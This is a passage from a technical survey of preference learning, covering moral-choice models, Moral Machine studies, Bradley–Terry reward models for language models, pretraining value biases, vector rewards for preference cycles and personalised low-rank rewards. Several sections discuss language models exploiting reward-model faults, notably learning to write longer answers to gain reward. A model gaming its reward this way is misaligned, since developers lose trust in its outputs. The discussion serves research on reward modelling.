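Someone who tallies, choosing whichever of two options is better on more features, can choose in a cycle. With three features, B can beat A on two, A can beat C on two, and C can beat B on two. No utility function can represent such a cycle. DM5 tallies, and it was the only simulated decider for which the two-stage model did not outperform both logistic regression and a neural network. Tallying fits the two-stage model only if the person first reduces each feature to two values, such as "has dependents" and "has none".

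### Accuracy on real choices

For real choices, Cousins and colleagues used data from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In Study One, the patients differed in child dependents, life gained from the transplant, alcohol consumption and past crimes. In Study Two, they differed in elderly dependents, life gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

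After cleaning the data, Cousins and colleagues had about 383 answers from each of 15 people in Study One and about 330 from each of 40 people in Study Two. Each simulated decider gave 1,000 answers. The team fitted a separate model to each decider, using a random 70 percent of the answers for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this 20 times. The table shows average accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets. The two-stage model in the table is the version trained with cross-entropy loss (log loss).

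| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | .90 (.06) | .90 (.05) | .89 (.10) |
| Logistic regression | .90 (.06) | .89 (.05) | .85 (.07) |
| Neural network | .89 (.05) | .86 (.06) | .87 (.08) |
| Additive model with smooth curves | .87 (.09) | .84 (.11) | .88 (.08) |
| Decision tree | .83 (.06) | .79 (.06) | .82 (.11) |

For real people, the two-stage model and logistic regression were almost equally accurate. Each person's test set had about 100 answers, so the gap of .01 in Study Two amounts to about one answer per person. The standard deviations are several times larger than this gap, but they mostly reflect that some people are easier to predict than others, whichever model is used. Comparing the models person by person is therefore more informative, and their accuracy was comparable for every participant.

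The two-stage model's advantage over the neural network in Study Two is larger, at .04, which suggests that structure helps when a learner has about 230 training answers. But the linear model beat the network by nearly as much. The two-stage model's gain over logistic regression is clearest for the simulated deciders, but they were programmed with the heuristics it was designed to capture.

Like the two-stage model, the additive model learns a separate curve for each feature, but it did worse on real choices than logistic regression, which suggests that flexible curves alone are not enough. The two-stage model may have benefited from also requiring each curve to only rise or only fall. This requirement could cause errors in Study Two, where obesity ranged from underweight to very morbidly obese, because a person might favour patients of normal weight over both extremes.

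Most applications have far fewer than 230 answers from one person. Cousins and colleagues also trained the models on 10 to 100 answers, and report that theirs needed fewer answers than the others to reach high accuracy. The evidence is again strongest for the simulated deciders, whose rules the researchers wrote and for whom the improvement was significant.

### People who change their answers

No model can predict every answer from a person who sometimes answers the same question differently. Boerstler and colleagues measured this inconsistency by repeating six pairs of patients, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. They changed the order of the patients and features to make the repetition harder to notice. They analysed 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two, all of whom had given at least 300 answers.

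Stability here is the share of times a person made their more frequent choice for a given pair. When one patient was clearly the better candidate, average stability was about 99 percent. For the four pairs that most divided participants, it was between 86 and 90 percent. Only five of the 52 people in Study Two were perfectly stable on all six pairs. The measure slightly overstates stability, since someone who tossed a coin each time would score about 59 percent over 20 repetitions.

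Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the three divisive pairs of Study Two, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds instead of 6. They were also less stable when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores). A random utility model predicts this, although the fit included the repeated answers, so some of the correlation may be automatic.

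These figures roughly limit how accurate a model can be. If a person chooses patient A 86 percent of the time, the best prediction is always "A", which will be wrong 14 percent of the time. Average stability over the repeated pairs was 96 percent in Study One and 93 percent in Study Two. Cousins and colleagues excluded those pairs from their tests, so the limit for their models could differ if the remaining pairs were easier or harder. But accuracy was already at 90 percent, so a better theory of how people choose may have been able to add only a few points.

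Boerstler and colleagues also asked whether people changed how they made decisions from day to day. They trained a random forest on each session separately and measured how often two forests made the same prediction over all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they did the same with a perfectly consistent decider, who goes through the features in a fixed order and decides by the first one on which the patients differ.

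| Forests compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Consistent decider, different sessions | 88% | 89% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75% | 73% |

They take the gap between the first two rows as evidence that people change their decision-making model between sessions. But the consistent decider never makes random errors. A person with fixed preferences who sometimes makes them would also produce less consistent forests, so the gap could be due to noise alone. The forests in the third row had up to ten times as much training data, so that row does not show that people agree with themselves barely more than with others. The second row shows that 60 answers are not enough to determine even a perfectly consistent rule, since two forests trained on different sets of 60 disagreed about more than one pair in ten.

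If people do change over the two weeks, the accuracies in the previous table are somewhat too high. A random split puts answers from the same day in both the training and test sets, but a real system would have to predict answers from later days.

Unstable answers also make it harder to reduce the number of comparisons by choosing informative questions. As a learner narrows down a person's weights, the pairs it still cannot predict are increasingly those the person finds difficult, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people answer these least consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the value of choosing questions depends on the learner's assumptions about the person's preferences and on how much the answers vary. For decisions as serious as who gets a kidney, Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking difficult questions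 more than once, on different days. This improves the data but leaves fewer comparisons for new pairs.

### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Cousins and colleagues mainly aimed to match how people think, and equal accuracy does not count against the claim that they did. They argue that people expect an AI system to justify a moral decision as a person would, and that nobody can check its decisions against a correct answer. One person interviewed by Keswani and colleagues worried that an AI system might not share their priorities because it does not think like a human.

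The example presented in most detail is P4, a participant in Study One. According to the two-stage model, P4 cared most about dependents and alcohol, and hardly at all about past crimes. Having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one. Years of life gained affected the choice only when neither patient had dependents. Logistic regression can show which features matter most, but it cannot express the last two patterns. For P4, logistic regression was 76 percent accurate and the two-stage model was 78 percent accurate.

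This is a plausible account of P4, but the data contain no explanation from P4 to compare it with. Different ways of thinking can lead to identical choices. One person might look first at whether a patient has dependents and consider years of life gained only to break a tie. Another might give 100 points for having dependents and one point for each year gained. If no patient can gain more than 25 years, they will always choose the same patient, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart. The simulated deciders show that the model can recover certain rules when people use them. Researchers would need other evidence, such as interviews with the same participants, to find out whether real people use these rules. Cousins and colleagues likewise call for studies with users.

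### Borrowing from other people's answers

Models can also get structure from other people's choices. The largest collection of moral comparisons comes from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot avoid everyone. It gathered about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries and territories, but a typical session has only 13 dilemmas.

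In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used these data to learn each person's preferences from eight answers. They reduced the 20 types of character and a few circumstances, such as crossing on a red light, to 18 more abstract features, such as "young" or "doctor". They described each person's choices with a linear Bradley–Terry model, with one weight per feature.

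Eight answers cannot determine 18 weights, so the model assumes that each person's weights come from a normal distribution for their group, and learns the group's distribution and everyone's weights together. This is called a hierarchical Bayesian model. The group's distribution acts as a soft prior on each member's weights. In a simplified example with one weight, suppose that a group's weights for sparing the young have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. One member's eight answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of 0 with a standard error of 1. The combined estimate is 1.6, which is closer to the group's mean because the group's distribution is more precise than the estimate from the member's answers.

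The group's distribution also records which weights tend to be high or low together. If people who care a lot about infants usually care a lot about pregnant women, the model can use a person's answer about an infant to help predict how that person would treat a pregnant woman.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on five further answers from each person, using groups of 4 to 128 people. They compared it with three simpler models:

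- one that gave each type of character a weight shared by everyone
- one that gave each abstract feature a weight shared by everyone
- one that learned each person's weights separately, with no information from the group.

The hierarchical model's accuracy rose steadily as the group grew. The separate models could not improve, because other people's answers did not affect them. Abstract features worked better than characters, and the hierarchical model did better with them than the shared weights did, so both the choice of features and allowing for individual differences helped.

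The groups in this test were random samples of visitors to the website, so pooling can help even when people don't share a country or culture. But like any prior centred on the average, pooling will make a person with unusual views look more conventional than they are when the model has only eight of their answers. This error matters more for moral advice than for film recommendations.

### Using a network to find missing rules

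Moral Machine also has enough data to train an unconstrained learner, though only to predict what people in general choose. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, compared a neural network with simple utility models on 12.5 million decisions. The best of their initial utility models gave each type of character a value, then subtracted one penalty from a side if saving it required the car to swerve and another if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. With as much data as a large laboratory experiment provides, the utility models did very well and the network did poorly. The network needed more than about 100,000 decisions to predict better than the utility models. With all the data, its accuracy was 77.4 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for the best utility model.

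The network's small lead helped identify specific mistakes in the utility model. In one dilemma, the car could save either a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally or a cat that was crossing legally, and had to swerve to save the woman. The network predicted that 80 percent of people would save her, and 78 percent did. The utility model predicted 41 percent, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People seem to also follow a rule that humans come before animals. Adding this rule and five similar ones, such as a preference for the young over the old, raised the utility model's accuracy to 77.1 percent.

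The same researchers developed this approach into a general method in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019). A scientist who wants to improve a theory usually looks at its largest errors, but in a big dataset these may reflect faults in the data. If y is the observed answer, f the true pattern and g the theory's prediction, then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + variance of the noise

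The method replaces y with the network's prediction. The prediction shows the theory's real errors more accurately than y does once the network has enough data to make its own errors small compared with the noise in y.

In one dilemma, 99.4 percent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The utility model had predicted 12 percent and the network 17 percent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 percent of people chose to kill the humans, so the network's prediction was probably closer to the truth than the data. Chance could not produce such a large discrepancy among 649 independent answers, so a recording error or repeated submissions by one visitor seems more likely.

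Agrawal and colleagues used the method to revise their utility model four times, on a sample of 15 million decisions. The model's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 76.8 percent, the same as the network's, and every rule in it remained readable. The team then tested three of the patterns it had found in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. In the first, participants were less willing to save a criminal than other humans when the alternative was a dog.

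Another pattern contradicts the assumption that each character has a fixed value. Suppose people choose between a girl and an old woman, and then between the same two with a younger woman added to each side. In an additive model the two younger women cancel out, so the choice should not change. The researchers predicted that it would change only if the girl's side was crossing illegally, because people excuse a child who breaks the rules unless an adult is with her. Three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant, and in seven of the eight cases where they predicted no difference, they found none.

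These experiments make it unlikely that the new rules merely fit quirks of the website. Finding the rules took millions of decisions, so the final model, like the mixture of theories for gambles, needed far more data than its few parameters suggest. The rules also describe the crowd better than they describe any one person. Even a table of the majority's choice in every dilemma would match only 80.4 percent of the individual decisions used to build it. To do better, a model would need information about the person choosing.

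## Reward models for language models

The studies of moral judgement described each option by a few features that the researchers had chosen. A chatbot's answer has no preset features, may run to hundreds of words, and is rarely identical to another answer. A reward model therefore has to extract features from the text, and most of these come from a language model already trained for another purpose.

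### From text to a score

To score an answer, a reward model takes the prompt and the answer as input in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The pretrained network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and the text before it. A final layer usually computes the score from the last token's vector, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector, like the linear rewards that Yao and colleagues studied.

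Training adjusts the weights, and usually the network as well, to reduce the average of

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where σ is the logistic function. This is the log loss of the Bradley–Terry model. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, the model gave the person's choice a 73 percent chance, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.31, and the pair pushes the two scores nearly three times as hard.

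As in any Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between scores matters, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this applies to each prompt separately. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, a score of 5 for a poem and 3 for tax advice does not mean the poem is better.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast the use of the Bradley-Terry formula in reward models with its use for ranking chatbots. One public ranking covers 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical dataset for reward models, each answer appears in only one comparison. A model that learned a separate utility for each answer would learn nothing about new answers from such data, so reward models rely on features that answers share.

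Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on fixed features recovers the true reward, up to a constant, as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the reward is a smooth function of the features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the error is proportional to n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, and s is larger for smoother rewards. With 2,048 features and s equal to 4, halving the bound would take about 2^513 times as many comparisons, so the theorem cannot explain why reward models work with tens of thousands. A more likely explanation is that pretrained features already correspond to things people care about, so a simple function of them is enough.

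### What the base model contributes

If pretraining acts as a prior, reward models built on different language models should differ even when they learn from the same comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this on ten leading open reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had the models score single words as answers to 54 variants of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead.

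Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about achievement. For Llama-based models, they included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement. The pattern reversed when the models ranked words for the worst thing. One developer trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

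Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models before they were trained as reward models. The logarithm of the ratio between two language models' probabilities for a word can serve as a reward, because training the first model on that reward would turn it into the second. They weighted this quantity to ignore words that neither model would use. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, the implied reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

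The team trained its own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings, to see how many comparisons it takes to overcome this prior. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early on, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. Using a second dataset, the team varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More comparisons reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to make the two models similar. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

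The prior can last even longer. Another team's Gemma-based and Llama-based models still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had added a penalty that preserves the network's ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues suggest the penalty may also preserve the network's values. If so, a developer who relies more on pretraining also keeps more of whatever else the language model has absorbed.

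These results concern one-word answers and mainly two kinds of value. They also test a hard case for learning from comparisons, because few annotators have to choose between freedom and love. A soft prior fades only on questions the comparisons cover, so the base model may have much less influence on whether a reward model prefers working code to broken code.

There is less evidence on how performance grows with the number of comparisons, and much of it comes from simulated choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons, with and without random errors. The errors were drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula and reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. In both cases, performance followed the trend the paper's theory predicts, but less closely with errors, probably because it takes more comparisons for the errors to average out.

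### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several answers does not need the Bradley–Terry formula. It only has to put the answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. For example, scoring three answers 1, 2 and 3 leads to the same pick as scoring them 1, 10 and 11.

One proposed alternative to the Bradley–Terry model is a simpler learner that splits each comparison into two records, one labelled "won" and the other "lost". An ordinary classifier then predicts the label from the prompt and a single answer, and the logarithm of the predicted odds of "won" serves as that answer's score. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, the classifier doesn't use information about which two answers were compared.

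Bradley–Terry and the classifier have the same target when independent processes supply the winning and losing answers. In that case, the log ratio of frequencies that Pukdee and colleagues derived for Bradley–Terry is also the log odds that an ideal classifier would predict. In other cases, the classifier learns how often an answer beats a typical rival. This rate resembles the Borda count, so it also depends on which rivals the developer included.

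Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, using prompts from the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. They used an existing reward model as the annotator, which was more likely to label a pair correctly when the true gap in reward was larger. To test a learned reward, they generated 500 answers to each new prompt, picked the one with the highest learned score, and checked its true score.

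The classifiers beat the Bradley–Terry models at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and they lost less accuracy as labelling errors became more common. The Bradley–Terry models did better only when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. Their extra structure therefore helped only with unusually clean labels, although one might have expected it to help most with noisy ones.

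Picking the best of 500 answers uses only their order, so this test suits the argument. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model, which makes the size of the gaps between scores matter too. Suppose the original model gives two answers equal probability, and one scores 1 point higher. With a standard penalty of strength 1, training raises that answer's probability to 73 percent. If a learner keeps the order but stretches the gap to 3 points, the probability becomes 95 percent.

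The experiments also suggest that comparing answers to different prompts can make each comparison more informative. Two answers by one language model to the same prompt are often of similar quality, which makes them hard to judge. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, only 67.5 percent of labels favour the better answer. With a standard deviation of 2, 77.8 percent do. Sun and colleagues obtained larger differences by comparing answers to different prompts, which improved the learned rewards substantially, except when answers to the same prompt already differed a lot. But their annotator was a program that could score any answer, and a person might find it much harder to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and tax advice.

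### Answers as vectors

The classifier still gives each answer one number, so it cannot represent a cycle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a different team from the creators of Community Alignment, replace the number with a vector. In the simplest version, answer A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, answer B has b₁ and b₂, and

log odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, as it should. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, the score difference used in the Bradley–Terry model.

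A cycle arises when three answers are equally spaced around a circle, because each one then beats the next by the same margin. If the circle has a radius of 1, the log odds of each answer beating the next are the sine of 120 degrees, or 0.87. The model can multiply this by a factor that depends on the prompt. A factor of 1.6 gives each answer an 80 percent chance of beating the next, as in the three-option cycle for which Bradley–Terry could only predict 50 percent. Longer vectors combine several circles.

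A network that processes both answers together can also represent cycles, but the order of the answers can affect its output. It also has to process 190 pairs to compare 20 answers, while the vector model processes each answer once.

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | 2 numbers | 4 numbers | 6 numbers | 8 numbers |
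|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 | 81.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 | 91.86 | 91.90 |

The gain was large for the small model and slight for the larger one. In further tests with Llama, three of 16 versions of the vector model did worse than Bradley–Terry, so design details mattered about as much as the vectors did. The gains are also little evidence about cycles in preferences, because RewardBench consists of separate pairs, and a model with one score per answer could get all of them right. The vectors' extra numbers may simply have made the small model easier to train.

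A second test, by Zhang and colleagues, did involve cycles. They searched the UltraFeedback dataset, which rates answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, for triples in which A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A. They built four sets of 216 to 363 cases. The vector model predicted 100 percent of the choices and Bradley–Terry 50 to 63 percent. A fixed ranking can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry was sometimes close to its limit of 67 percent. The test shows that the vector model can represent cycles, but the researchers assembled these cycles from ratings, and no one had actually made cyclic choices.

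Dropping transitivity can also raise the number of comparisons needed, because a learner that estimates each pair separately cannot use data from one pair to estimate another. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) adds that the larger errors give a language model more to exploit when it trains on the learned preferences. This argument overstates the problem for the vector model, which shares information across pairs through its features.

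### How common cycles are

Whether the extra flexibility is worthwhile depends on how often real preferences form cycles. Most of the available figures are for language models acting as judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports inconsistent judgements for about 3 to 10 percent of triples of answers in two of its settings, with a stronger judge inconsistent less often than a weaker one. Judging by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found inconsistent triples both when the compared chatbots were close in quality and when they were far apart.

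Comparable figures for people are hard to find, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Such a dataset would need repeated judgments of the same pairs, because random error alone can produce cycles. For example, if a person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and three answers have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, judging each pair once produces a cycle about 13 percent of the time.

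Pooling also produces cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that cycles in a language model's pooled choices can come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, much as a group's pooled choices can form a cycle even when each person is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under an assumption about how people's rankings vary, the chance that majority votes over three answers form a cycle never falls below a fixed level. Adding answers creates more triples that might form a cycle. If 30 answers were split into ten separate triples, each with a 5 percent chance of forming a cycle, at least one triple would do so about 40 percent of the time.

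A cycle in pooled data may therefore require a model of who is choosing rather than one that permits cycles. For data with both an overall ranking and some cycles, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes modeling the two separately.

### Scoring named qualities

Other researchers add structure. Their models score an answer on qualities that people can name, then combine the scores:

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × brevity + …

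Suppose answer A scores 9 for accuracy and 3 for brevity, and answer B scores 7 and 8. With weights of 3 and 1, A wins by 30 to 29. With weights of 2 and 1, B wins by 22 to 21. A developer can read and debate these weights, which is impossible with weights on 2,048 unnamed features. If the scores for each quality are already available, the comparisons only have to determine a few weights. Under the d/n rate for linear rewards, four weights need about one five-hundredth as many comparisons as 2,048.

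Zhang and colleagues point out that these models typically require people to rate every quality separately to supply the scores, so some of the effort saved on comparisons goes into ratings instead.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, avoid the extra ratings by using qualities that a program can measure. They gave ten pretrained models four additional features: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how close it is in meaning to the prompt. The reward is the sum of the usual score from the text, a weighted sum of the four features, and terms for interactions between the features and the text. They trained the models on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF and tested them on 8,550 others. The table shows the results for the best model. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn preferred answer scores higher than a randomly drawn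 rejected one.

| Input | ROC-AUC | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

Accuracy rose by 7 to 11 percentage points for all ten models. The four features' separate gains in the table add up to 16 points, but using all four together added only 11, so their effects partly overlap.

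All four features can be calculated from text that the network already receives. They therefore act as a structural prior, adding no information but removing the need for the network to learn the features itself. A structural prior should help most when comparisons are scarce, so a gain of 11 points after 160,800 comparisons is surprisingly large. With 8,550 test pairs, chance could explain only about one point of the gain, but a poorly trained text-only model could explain much more. Oprea and Bâra give no error bars, and the result needs replication.

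The combined model is also harder to interpret than a plain list of weights, because the text still contributes its own score and each feature's effect can depend on the text around it. Oprea and Bâra report that the features have weak individual effects and influence the reward mainly through their interactions.

### Length and other accidental cues

A reward model learns whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, including features that nobody meant to reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an annotator may prefer a confident answer even when it is wrong. The source of the rejected answers also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that they may come from the same language model as the preferred answers, from an earlier version, or from people. If they come from a weaker model, the reward model can predict many choices by recognising the weaker model's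 style.

Length is an especially easy cue to learn, although it can be weak in the data. In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra found that winning answers average 956 characters and losing answers 940. So small a difference seems unlikely to raise accuracy by three points, unless length matters mainly in combination with other features.

A small bias in a reward model can do a lot of harm once a language model trains on the reward. Suppose that a reward model adds 0.1 points for every 100 extra tokens. If two equally good answers differ by ten tokens, this raises the predicted probability that people choose the longer one by a quarter of a percentage point, too little for any accuracy test to detect. But a language model that learns to write 1,000 extra tokens gains a full point, and the reward model predicts that people will choose the longer answer 73 percent of the time.

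Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and its answers grew longer. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and learned to favour those that scored best against the others. GPT-4-turbo then judged the model's answers against its own on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test. The table shows the results after the third round. The length-controlled win rate is adjusted to reduce the judge's bias towards long answers.

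| Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.3% | 23.1% | 1,959 |
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| Vector, 2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| Vector, 8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The vector models gave a higher raw win rate than Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons, which covered two sizes of reward model, two training methods and three rounds. Their length-controlled win rate was lower in ten of the 12. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may better capture the value of comprehensive answers. The results fit equally well with the explanation that the vector models, being more flexible, learned more thoroughly to use length as a cue.

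As a remedy, they divided each update to the language model by the length of the answer. After one round with the 2B reward models, the length-controlled win rates were 45.6 percent for vectors and 45.5 percent for Bradley–Terry, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Without the correction, the rates were 55.7 and 53.2 percent in the same round with the same judge. If the two tests are comparable, the correction lowered the win rates by 8 to 10 points and did not shorten the answers. These were initial results with a single setting.

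Constraining the reward model itself also has drawbacks. A named length feature lets a developer see part of the effect of length, but setting its weight to zero would not remove that effect entirely, because the text vector also reflects length. A model that ignored length altogether would do worse on questions that need a long answer. The low-percentile scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues used against jailbreaks also reduced accuracy on helpfulness somewhat.

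### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

Training a language model on a reward favors answers with high scores, so it can find faults in the reward model that are too rare to noticeably affect a benchmark. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one answer in 1,000. Only about 0.2 percent of random pairs contain such an answer, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But 500 answers to one prompt have a 39 percent chance of including at least one overrated answer, and a procedure that picks the highest score will choose it.

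Accuracy also does not measure the size of the gaps between scores, which affects how far training moves the language model. Reward models with similar accuracy can still differ on subjects that the benchmark does not cover. The ten models that Christian and colleagues examined were all near the top of RewardBench, but they differed systematically in which values they ranked highest.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce better language models. The 8B Bradley–Terry model scored almost 16 points higher on RewardBench than the 2B version, but the language model trained on the 2B version had the higher win rate, with or without the adjustment for length. With their other training method, the language model trained on the 2B version had the higher raw win rate, while the one trained on the 8B version had the higher adjusted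 rate. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the language model trained on the 8B vector model fell from 8.03 out of 10 before training to 7.54 after three rounds, even though vector models of that size had the highest RewardBench scores.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The judges were also language models, which can share a reward model's bias toward long answers. A high win rate may therefore reflect this shared bias, and only human judges can settle whether the longer answers were better.

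## Reward models for individual users

A reward model shared by all users learns a compromise between their preferences. If half of them prefer formal answers and half prefer casual ones, it scores the two about equally and predicts each user's choice no better than chance. A separate model for each user would avoid this, but no user supplies enough comparisons to train one. When a vector of 4,096 numbers describes each answer, a linear reward model has 4,096 weights to learn. The median user in PRISM supplies 19 comparisons, and countless sets of weights fit all 19 perfectly but give different predictions for a twentieth.

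Other users' comparisons can help because users often share tastes. Suppose that 80 percent of users choose the shorter of two answers three times in four, and the other 20 percent choose the longer one three times in four. A new user picks the longer answer in three comparisons out of four. The odds that this user belongs to the majority start at 4 to 1. Each choice of the longer answer divides the odds by 3, and the one choice of the shorter answer multiplies them by 3. The odds therefore fall to 4 to 9, which gives the user a 69 percent chance of belonging to the minority. Four comparisons are enough for this estimate only because earlier users' comparisons showed that there are two types of user.

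Kim and colleagues similarly used other people's moral judgements as a prior on each person's weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compared three approaches on PRISM and a second dataset. Separate models for each user performed poorly. PReF, which also learns from other users, had a 10 to 15 percent higher ROC-AUC than a single shared reward when users had given fewer than about ten answers.

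### A few shared directions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that every user's reward is a weighted mix of a few reward functions that all users share. Researchers call this a low-rank model. Recommender systems have long used the same assumption to predict a user's opinion of thousands of items from a few comparisons. Nobody could list every possible answer to every prompt, so LoRe calculates the shared rewards from the text. It predicts a choice between answers A and B in four steps:

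1. A pretrained reward model turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a vector of 4,096 numbers. LoRe subtracts B's vector from A's to get Δ.
2. A table V, with 4,096 rows and K columns, turns Δ into K numbers. Each column is a shared direction, and each number shows how far A is ahead of B in that direction.
3. LoRe multiplies the K numbers by the user's K weights, w_u, and adds up the results.
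4. The logistic function σ turns the total into a probability.

In one line,

P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(Δ × V × w_u)

Suppose K is 2 and the directions happen to measure detail and warmth. Answer A scores 2 points higher than B on detail and 1 point lower on warmth. For a user with weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on warmth, the total is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, which gives an 80 percent chance of choosing A. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40 percent. In practice, the directions come from the data and may not match anything people can name.

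LoRe first fits V and the weights of all existing users together, counting every user equally regardless of how many comparisons they gave. For a new user, it keeps V fixed and fits only that user's weights. With K = 8, it fits 8 numbers instead of 4,096, so under the d/n rate for linear rewards the user needs about one five-hundredth as many comparisons.

The rest of the information has to come from the existing users. With K = 8, V contains 32,768 numbers. In the PRISM experiment, 643 existing users supplied an average of 3.84 comparisons each, or about 2,500 in total, so V would have about 13 numbers for every comparison. If V fits noise in those comparisons, a new user's weights can't correct it, because they only set how V's components are combined.

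### Tastes outside the shared directions

A user may care about something that V leaves out. Suppose the columns of V measure detail and warmth, and a new user cares only about humour. If funny answers are no more detailed or warm than others, no weighting of the two columns predicts this user's choices. A learner that could pick any weights would set them close to zero and give each answer in a pair about a 50 percent chance of being preferred. LoRe requires the weights to be at least zero and to sum to one, so it would usually keep making definite predictions and be right about half the time. More comparisons from the user would not help, because they can change only the weights.

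Average accuracy can hide this failure. If such users make up 2 percent of the population and the model predicts everyone else's choices with 70 percent accuracy, they lower the average by only 0.4 percentage points.

The ban on negative weights also means that if V has one column, LoRe ranks answers in the same order for every user, even those who dislike what others like. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 60 simulated users who often disagreed. With one column, LoRe predicted 50.9 percent of their choices, while a method that allowed negative weights predicted 89.0 percent. With two columns, LoRe reached 88.8 percent, because the second can point the opposite way to the first.

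### Other ways to learn from earlier users

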